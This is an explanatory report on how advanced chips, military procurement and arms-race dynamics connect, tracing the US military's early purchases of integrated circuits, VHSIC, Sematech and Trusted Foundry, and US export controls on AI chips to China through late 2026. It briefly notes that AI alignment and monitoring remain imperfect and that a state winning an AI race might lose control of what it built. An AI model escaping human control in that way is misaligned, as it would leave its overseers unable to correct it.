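# Advanced chips, military procurement and the race among states to build AGI-enabled weapons

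## How chips, general AI and weapons are connected

An industry is militarised when military needs come to determine what it makes, for whom and under what rules. In the case of computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI), people worry that governments might turn a mostly civilian business towards weapons by buying from it, financing it, regulating it and sometimes coercing it. They also worry that states afraid of falling behind a rival might hurry to field weapons that depend on autonomous or general AI before anyone can predict how such weapons will behave. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. It draws on the history of defence procurement (the purchase of equipment, software and services for armed forces), the theory of arms races, and a newer literature about AI more capable than people.

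General AI and AI-enabled weapons both depend on advanced chips. Large AI models need enormous amounts of calculation, or "compute", and very few firms can make the chips that supply it.

### How an advanced chip is made

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories, and neither do AMD, Google or Amazon. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the layout to a foundry, a company whose factories ("fabs") make chips that other firms have designed. There, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chemical steps etch the pattern into the wafer or add material to it, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers, until each chip on the wafer holds tens of billions of tiny switches.

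The finest patterns on chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the machines that use it. According to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, one machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

The next stage, fabrication, is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, controls about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication. Most leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The political scientist Sarah Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, observes that American chip policy under both Biden and Trump has centred on this fact. The fabs' location also makes them possible targets in a conflict.

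After fabrication, a processor still needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to become an AI chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging places the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring. TSMC also does most of this packaging.

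High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have been scarcer than the processors themselves. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Phones, personal computers and network equipment use the same processor production lines, so an AI firm that needed more processors could outbid other customers, whereas memory and packaging had few other customers to outbid. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which the group expects to remain short through 2027. The estimates are based on company revenues and assumed prices rather than counts of chips, but the gap between 90 and 12 per cent is wide enough that it would remain even if they were considerably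 off.

### Which chips armed forces use

Most weapons don't need advanced chips. The chips inside drones and missiles steer motors, read sensors and handle radio signals, and cheap, old designs do this well. Roughly two-thirds of all chips are still made with technology that reached the market before 2005, according to a figure put to the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar in an interview (Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*). Kumar adds that older chips withstand harsh conditions much better than advanced ones, so some aerospace and defence equipment may never be able to switch. Kreps points out, however, that many weapons rely on parts that nobody makes at scale any longer, which the military then buys on secondary markets where counterfeits circulate. Drones that recognise targets on board are a partial exception because they carry small, more recent AI processors, but these fit on a circuit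 board and have little in common with a data centre.

Satellites and nuclear weapons need radiation-hardened chips, because a charged particle can flip a stored bit or short a circuit. Makers of these chips use special materials, duplicated circuits and long testing. For other sensitive equipment, such as encryption devices, the concern is tampering, so the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) accredits trusted suppliers. These specialized chips are made in tiny volumes, and their designs usually trail commercial ones by several generations.

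Data-centre chips train and run the large models that armed forces now use for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning. They are the only military chips that tie weapons closely to leading-edge chipmaking. A state cut off from TSMC and ASML could go on building missiles for years, but it would have much more trouble training a frontier model. Defence was the chip industry's original customer, but the commercial market is now far larger, so armed forces depend on the companies that supply frontier compute much more than those companies depend on them.

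### What AI can do, and what the terms mean

In December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents: given a goal, they plan the steps, write and run code, and check their own results, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Progress on the battlefield looks more modest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone which plans its route, finds its target and chooses how to strike entirely by itself. (The same paper later says that Russia is already fielding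 fully autonomous systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the more careful passage says only that Russia has come closest.)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require it to match the most competent humans. They note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

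In September 2026, the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the definition of AI already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The president's science adviser was also given 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). An American official who speaks of super intelligence in weapons may therefore mean ordinary software.

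An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The wording follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's standing policy on the subject, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, however clever or crude the machine:

- With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
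- With a human "on the loop", it selects targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- With the human "out of the loop", it needs no one after activation.

US policy does not forbid even the last of these, and states have not agreed on a definition. CSIS argues that the American definition should also cover software, because a program that fuses sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them makes the lethal choice that the drone merely carries out. If the Pentagon adopted that reading, large models in data centres could fall under rules that people now associate with drones.

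An AGI-enabled weapon is harder to define, but the working definition here is a weapon, cyber capability or command system whose military value depends on general AI rather than on a narrow program. It need not be autonomous. A model that plans a whole campaign for officers to approve would qualify. Autonomous weapons can also work without general AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last century, loiters over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Rendall and colleagues list several feared capabilities, including new biological weapons, the ability to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that lets nothing through. Cyberattack is perhaps the most readily available capability, and Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes cyber capabilities.

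The expert literature is vague too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume of papers commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors remark in a footnote that several contributors describe a competition to reach an "undefined AGI-enabled weapon capability". States in the nuclear race knew what a bomb was, and could tell who had one when it was tested. If the goal is undefined, no state can be sure whether it has won or lost. Congress has noticed this gap, and a compromise defence bill in December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a committee on the military implications of AGI, as described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

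### What a state can do with an industry

Governments have several ways to get what they want from chip and AI companies, and they differ in who pays and who decides.

- A customer pays for a product and can ask for changes. The US Air Force bought early integrated circuits at prices that no commercial buyer would accept.
- A funder pays before there is a product. Washington financed decades of basic research in AI.
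- An owner holds shares and has an interest in the firm's survival. The US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.
- A regulator decides what a firm may sell and to whom, as the United States does when it restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.
- A compeller makes a firm supply what it would rather withhold, or supply it on terms it has refused. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can order companies to put defence contracts first.

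These categories overlap. A big enough customer can compel a company without a statute by threatening to take its money elsewhere. According to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 urged closer work with AI companies provided that they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Whether that condition is a customer's preference or a form of compulsion depends on how much a company stands to lose by refusing. Kreps sees a reversal in the balance of influence since the Cold War, because defence money helped to create the chip industry, whereas frontier AI developed mainly inside private firms and the government became a buyer later.

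### Security dilemmas and arms races

States sometimes rush to acquire such weapons out of ambition, but cautious states can end up doing the same. The political scientist John Herz described the general pattern in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours can see its arms but not its intentions, so they arm in reply. They all spend more without becoming safer. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive preparations look just like offensive ones.

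AI does badly on the second count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that its civilian and military applications are closely integrated and often functionally identical. In satellite images, a data centre used to design medicines looks like one used to plan cyberattacks. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack. James Fearon argues in the same volume that decoys, randomisation and other countermeasures would defeat an AI-planned first strike on a nuclear power. Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of such a strike could still start a war.

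Not every military build-up is an arms race. Armed forces replace worn-out equipment and adopt new technology whether or not a rival does the same. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gave a simple way to mark the difference. Let *x* be one state's level of arms and *y* its rival's. Then the rate at which *x* changes is

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

where *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival, *a* is the drag of cost, and *g* stands for motives that have nothing to do with the rival's present arsenal, such as ageing equipment or old grievances. If *k* is zero, the state's arms settle at *g*/*a* whatever the rival does. That is ordinary modernisation. If both states react, and are alike in other respects, each settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *a* at 1, *g* at 10 and *k* at 0.5, each ends up with 20 units of arms where it would have been content with 10. If *k* reaches *a*, there is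 no ceiling at all.

So a large budget does not prove that there is a race; that would take signs that states are reacting to each other. The Congressional Research Service notes one such sign: US officials have said that competitors might compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons by doing so first. This is the kind of reaction that *k* represents. But CSIS complains that American work on battlefield software goes overwhelmingly into connecting older systems to each other, which looks more like *g*.

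AI complicates the calculation because nobody can observe *y*. Unlike planes and missiles, AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues stress, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Each state therefore reacts to its own estimate of the other. Kreps, in the 2025 volume, concludes that the long, murky period before AGI is the dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the danger because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency, and a race is a poor way to achieve that.

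Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might lose control of what it has built, a hazard that Richardson's equation has no term for. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. If they are right, the United States is reacting to a Chinese build-up (*y* in the equation) that is partly imaginary. But the American build-up that follows is real, and it enters China's side of the equation whatever Beijing first intended.

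## When the US military was the chip industry's main customer

For a few years in the 1960s, the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies sold. An integrated circuit, the ancestor of every modern chip, is a single piece of semiconductor containing several transistors and other components and the connections between them. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the first ones in 1958 and 1959. They worked, but they were expensive and civilian firms doubted them. IBM was then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the government's role in the industry, reports that IBM decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers.

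### Why a missile and a spacecraft needed integrated circuits

The Air Force's electronics were unreliable because they consisted of separate parts joined by wire and solder, and every part and joint could fail. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, describes a twelvefold rise in active electronic components between the B-17 bomber of the Second World War and the B-58 of the late 1950s. Some equipment ran for only minutes between failures.

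Kreps recounts that Texas Instruments built two computers for the Air Force that did the same job, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. If each part had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission, and a single failure stopped the computer, the first machine would complete about 41 per cent of its missions (0.9999 to the power of 9,000) and the second about 94 per cent. This assumes that an integrated circuit was no more likely to fail than a single transistor or resistor, which nobody could be sure of in 1961.

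Weight mattered too. In 1962 the Air Force wanted its Minuteman nuclear missile to fly farther without giving up payload or reliability. A new propulsion system would have required costly development and testing. The alternative was to shrink the guidance electronics. Autonetics, the company responsible for them, recommended integrated circuits over thin films (components deposited on an inert base) and micro-modules (stacks of tiny separate parts). That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 custom circuits for the new version, Minuteman II. The Computer History Museum calls this the industry's first major custom design programme for integrated circuits. The lighter computer added many miles to the missile's range.

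NASA, the civilian space agency, had made its choice slightly earlier. The guidance computer for the Apollo moon landings had to fit in a small spacecraft and work without breaking down. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed it around one Fairchild circuit, a simple logic gate with three inputs. Any logical operation can be built from these gates, so the engineers could buy and test a single part in bulk. Each computer used about 4,000 of them. The Computer History Museum (2017) notes that some advisers objected to the choice because the circuits might prove unreliable. By about 1965, tests indicated an expected life of 20 million hours for each circuit, or more than 2,000 years.

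Apollo and Minuteman, the best-known buyers, can't account for the whole market. The museum calls Apollo the largest consumer of integrated circuits through 1965, with 200,000 bought at $20 to $30 each. That is $4 million to $6 million, or around a twentieth of what the government spent on integrated circuits in those years. Minuteman had overtaken Apollo by 1965, but either many smaller projects still bought a large part of the output or the museum's count leaves out some of Apollo's purchases. Some smaller projects did use integrated circuits. A NASA satellite carried them into space in November 1963, and the Navy ordered them for navigation equipment on its Polaris submarines. Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild, wrote in April 1965 that the technology was "almost mandatory for new military systems".

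### How military orders made civilian chips cheap

The historian Leslie Berlin, quoted in FedTech (2018), says the Pentagon was "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit". Slomovic reprints the yearly figures, including the economist John Tilton's estimates for the first three figures on government purchases. "Government" here includes the armed forces, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the Federal Aviation Agency.

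| Year | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Purchases by everyone else ($ million) | Total sales of integrated circuits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 | 312 |

Prices fell sharply over the same period. Air Force Systems Command counted about 2 million circuits sold in 1964 and forecast 8 million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966. Dividing the sales in the table by these numbers gives an average price of roughly $20 in 1964, $10 in 1965 and $5.50 in 1966. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) puts the $20 average a year earlier, in 1963, and forecasts an average of $1 by 1970.

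Chipmakers could cut prices because they got better at making chips. Processing a wafer costs much the same however many of its chips work, so the cost of a good chip depends heavily on the yield, the share that pass every test. Slomovic gives typical 1970s yields of about 9 per cent for a new product and 26 per cent for a mature one, so a manufacturer with a mature product got almost three times as many saleable chips from the same number of wafers. Manufacturers could raise the yield only by making a lot of chips and finding out what ruined them.

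Economists call this pattern a learning curve. If each doubling of total output to date cuts the unit cost by a fraction *r*, then after *n* doublings a circuit that first cost *c* will cost

*c* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The economist David Mowery reports in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* that Tilton put *r* at 20 to 30 per cent for early semiconductor devices. We can check this against the Air Force's numbers. Leaving aside the small output before 1964, the industry's cumulative output grew from 2 million circuits to 37 million by the end of 1966, a little over four doublings. At Tilton's rates, the price of a $20 circuit should have fallen to between $4.50 and $8, and $5.50 is within that range. The check is rough, because two of the three unit counts were forecasts and competition also lowers prices. But learning at this rate is enough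 to explain most of the fall.

Through the end of 1964, the US government supplied $54 million of the $61 million spent on integrated circuits. Private purchases then rose from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968. The first commercial product to contain an integrated circuit was a Zenith hearing aid. In 1964 a start-up, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first commercial computer to use them. IBM did not follow until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*.

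Government contracts also helped by giving firms progress payments before they delivered anything, and military engineers reported faults in detail. The Pentagon insisted on a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part, so that one firm's production trouble could not hold up a missile. To comply, chipmakers had to show competitors their designs and some of their methods. Mowery thinks this rule and the Pentagon's willingness to buy from newcomers did much to fill the industry with competing firms. However, new firms received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts in 1959, although they made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales.

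### How the military lost its influence

The government's purchases of integrated circuits rose every year in the table, but its share fell by nearly two-thirds because other customers' purchases grew faster. Federal purchases of all semiconductors also rose, from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977 (not adjusted for inflation), while the government's share fell from 48 per cent to 12. A different set of figures in Mowery's paper puts the government share of integrated circuits at 55 per cent in 1965, well below Slomovic's 72, and at 10 per cent in 1978. The two series differ on how early the share fell, but both show a large decline.

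Once chipmakers had other customers, the Pentagon was an awkward one to supply. It wanted parts that tolerated extreme temperatures and radiation, with elaborate paperwork to prove their reliability. It expected a firm to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, long after commercial buyers had switched to newer ones, and its orders rose and fell unpredictably. Many firms stopped seeking its business. By the 1970s military-grade chips often performed worse than those in civilian products, and innovations tended to pass from consumer goods to weapons, reversing the earlier pattern.

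### VHSIC

The Pentagon first responded by funding chips of its own. It planned the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme in 1979 and began it in 1980, aiming to produce fast chips for weapons and close the gap with commercial technology. Ruth Davis, a Pentagon official, expected the programme to benefit commercial as well as military users, as she wrote in *The DoD Initiative in Integrated Circuits* (1979). In a covering letter to the Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits*, the board's chairman, Norman Augustine, ranked VHSIC among the Pentagon's two or three most important technology programmes.

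VHSIC was meant to take six years and cost slightly more than $200 million, but it lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Six contractors, including IBM, Texas Instruments and Honeywell, designed a first generation of chips with features 1.25 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and three of them went on to attempt 0.5-micron features.

Slomovic, writing while the work was still going on, found that the first generation had met its technical goal, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of 1979. Mowery says the programme failed to meet its objectives. They differ largely because they count different things as success. The chips worked, but by 1988 only one weapons system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on an untried part that cost more than the old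 one. Their predecessors had taken such a risk in 1962, but by the 1980s a failure meant an overspent budget and bad publicity.

The Pentagon made matters worse by restricting commercial use of VHSIC technology for fear that the Soviet Union would copy it. The contractors had committed about $300 million of their own money and some of their best engineers, probably in the hope of civilian sales. They worried that Japanese firms would take those markets while the best American work was limited to military use. Intel had refused to take part from the start, and by 1988 it was about to announce a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

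### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme that looks much like today's competition over AI. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort to build computers that could reason. Many in Congress found this more urgent than any threat from communist states, according to a history by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan, and he and his colleagues came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track. He still used Japan to win over Congress, later admitting that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

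The security dilemma usually involves honest mistakes about a rival. In this case, the officials asking for money had examined the Japanese competition and thought little of it, but they kept that to themselves because fear was useful. Some people in computing and microelectronics did sincerely regard Japan as the greatest danger. But a legislature that hears about a race mainly from people who want to compete in it cannot easily distinguish sincere warnings from salesmanship.

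The Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to create an American AI industry and to tie its research to military uses, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA spent roughly $1 billion on it over ten years. Close to half of the research money went to companies, and private investors followed. The programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition, but it came nowhere near general machine intelligence. Japan didn't either, and it ended its Fifth Generation project in the early 1990s. Neither country won the race or suffered the fate that Congress had feared for the loser.

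### Sematech

Japan did lead in memory chips, although its supposed lead in AI was not real. Orders to American chipmakers fell suddenly at the end of 1984, and the industry argued in Washington that its decline endangered national security. The Defense Science Board agreed that the armed forces needed a healthy civilian chip industry. In 1987 fourteen companies with more than 80 per cent of American production capacity formed Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing. The Pentagon supplied about $100 million a year, which was half of the budget according to Mowery and two-fifths according to Slomovic.

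The Pentagon was now financing methods for making civilian products, in the hope that weapons would eventually benefit. Sematech's original plan failed because competitors would not share their best manufacturing knowledge. Sematech then turned to joint work between chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, which went better. Federal funding had ended by 1997.

American companies regained market share in the early 1990s, and Sematech's supporters took some credit. Mowery is more doubtful. Japanese manufacturers were weakening in those years anyway, and new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were buying a lot of American equipment. Still, the member companies kept paying for Sematech after the subsidy stopped, which suggests they saw some value in it.

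### Trusted Foundry

By the early 2000s the Pentagon worried more about tampering than speed. Chipmaking was moving to Asia, and someone in a foreign fab might copy or alter a weapon's circuits. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency contracted with IBM for secure access to its American fabs, including for the small batches that commercial foundries dislike. IBM was the program's only source of leading-edge chips.

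The arrangement depended on IBM but was not essential to the company's business. IBM was losing money on manufacturing, and in 2015 it handed its fabs to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. GlobalFoundries kept up the secure production, but in 2018 it stopped developing the most advanced chips because they cost too much. A ten-year contract from 2023 allows the Pentagon to spend up to $3.1 billion on trustworthy chips of older types from GlobalFoundries. The Pentagon has turned to Intel for newer ones, under a programme called Secure Enclave.

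The military's share of chip demand is now tiny. Simon-Kucher, a consultancy, puts the US Defense Department's share at about 4 per cent, and figures of 1 or 2 per cent are also common. The 4 per cent figure may be unreliable, because the consultancy also says that the Pentagon took 80 to 90 per cent of semiconductor capacity in the 1950s, about twice what official statistics show for that decade. On any of these numbers, a chipmaker could lose the Pentagon's business with little effect on its revenue.

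### Does military buying speed an industry up or hold it back?

Kreps takes the integrated circuit as proof that a government can speed up a technology's development by taking risks that private buyers refuse. Others take the gloomier view that military work diverts skilled people and factory space to products that nobody else wants.

The history of the 1960s supports Kreps, but the government was better at buying chips than at choosing which technology to develop. The Army spent $26 million on micro-modules, the Navy backed thin films, and the Air Force preferred molecular electronics, in which a block of material would do a circuit's job without recognisable parts. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments devised his circuit without government money, although he knew what the armed forces wanted. Kreps notes that the Army was funding the module work assigned to Kilby, who thought it was a dead end.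 A 1977 MIT study quoted by Slomovic found that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations resulted directly from defence-sponsored projects. Air Force Systems Command, itself part of the Air Force, credits the service's foresight, but the Air Force's purchasing deserves more of the credit than its research plans. It said what it needed and paid well for products that met the need, whoever had made them.

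Without military demand, civilian customers would probably still have supported the chip industry's growth, but later, and nobody knows how much later. IBM's caution suggests that large private buyers were waiting for somebody else to bring down the price of the circuits and prove that they worked. Western Europe is a partial comparison. Its defence ministries gave most of their money to established suppliers, and far fewer new chip firms appeared there. But European military and space programmes were also smaller, so procurement policy can't fully explain the difference.

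The argument that military work diverted the chip industry's effort rests mainly on VHSIC. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged that the programme absorbed virtually all of the department's silicon research money during the 1980s. It certainly occupied good engineers. Yet General Electric and Raytheon, which were not among the contractors chosen to build the chips, spent their own money on similar ones. Slomovic concludes that VHSIC was a logical next step in chip development rather than a military oddity. If so, the engineers were working on roughly the right problem, and the waste came from the secrecy rules and from weapons managers who would not use the result. Firms that disliked the terms could also stay out, as Intel did, which limited the damage to the industry.

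Both readings seem to understate how much timing matters. In 1962 the Air Force could buy the industry's whole output without depriving others, because hardly anyone else wanted it, and its orders led firms to build production lines that later supplied civilian buyers. In 2026, customers for AI chips are already competing for scarce memory. A large military order would eventually raise output, but until new factories opened it would mostly put the Pentagon ahead of other buyers.

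## US limits on selling AI chips to China, and China's drive to make its own

By the 2020s the Pentagon bought too few chips to influence the industry as a customer, but the US government could still do so through regulation. In October 2022 it barred American companies from selling their best AI chips to China. It gave a military reason for the ban, though most of the buyers were cloud companies, app makers and other civilian businesses. The ban gave China more reason to speed up the development of its own chip industry, on which it was already spending heavily.

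### The October 2022 rules

Earlier American rules depended largely on who the customer was, so a Chinese search engine could usually buy advanced US chips but a Chinese weapons laboratory legally could not. The new rules covered the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced them in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Its examples of such applications included weapons of mass destruction, military planning and autonomous military systems.

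CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says the US rules cut off China's access to the fastest chips, the software for designing equivalents, the machines for making them, and the parts for building those machines. Taiwan makes most of the chips, so Washington also claimed authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. According to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, every high-end chip in the world has some American connection, and China had no equally good domestic substitutes.

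The controls covered the whole country partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian firms, universities and technology serve the armed forces, and vice versa. US officials therefore could not be sure where a chip would end up. The American aim had also changed, according to Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who said that the United States used to try to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* treats this as a fundamental change in American strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), another Washington think tank, observed that the change all but erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

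The press release described the aim as keeping chips out of weapons, which requires a government to know who uses each chip. The rules were suited to a different aim, keeping a large lead over China's whole economy, which requires limiting how much computing power reaches the country, whoever uses it.

### How the rules measure a chip

The regulators' main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

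TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Most AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so both modes give the same score. (The legal text counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same result.) Nvidia often assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros, which doubles the advertised speed. The rules don't allow this assumption, so only half of that speed counts.

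The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions of three chips give these results:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per square millimetre of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| H20 (made for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The A100's processing performance is 4 per cent above the US export-control threshold, the H100's is more than three times the threshold, and the H20's is about half of it.

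The 2022 controls applied to a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the chips they were based on but communicated at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell them legally for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which surprised many American observers in the winter of 2024–25.

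The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test of link speed. It added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the controls by selling many small, fast chips in place of one large one. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A middle tier, with lighter requirements, began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

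The H20 meets neither test for the middle tier, because its TPP is 32 points too low for one and its density is slightly too low for the other. Nvidia evidently designed it with the regulation in mind. The H20 was also better at running finished models than its TPP indicates. TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does (4 terabytes per second against 3.35).

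### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration kept tightening the rules until its last days. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

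In April 2025 Trump's Commerce Department halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring licences, but it relented in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. Trump also announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip. Washington had justified the restriction on military grounds, but was now using it as a bargaining tool and possibly a source of income.

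After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump went further and agreed to sell the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic and more memory. In January 2026 the bureau put this into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the old threshold and just above the score of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, remained off limits. The seller had to certify, among other things, that:

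- exports would not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take foundry capacity away from American users;
- shipments to China would not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers;
- the buyer was not a prohibited military user and would screen its own remote customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export.

Two of the four conditions protect American buyers from shortage. They have more to do with commercial advantage than with weapons.

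The Chinese government then became the obstacle. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let some in under import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong probably suited both countries' rules, because US export law treats it as part of China and Chinese law treats it as outside the mainland.

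About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in China in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time or the stockpile figure is too high.

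### The rules in force in December 2026

The January policy still governs shipments to China. The main change since then concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls had applied only to the physical chips, so a Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them.

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold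 by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

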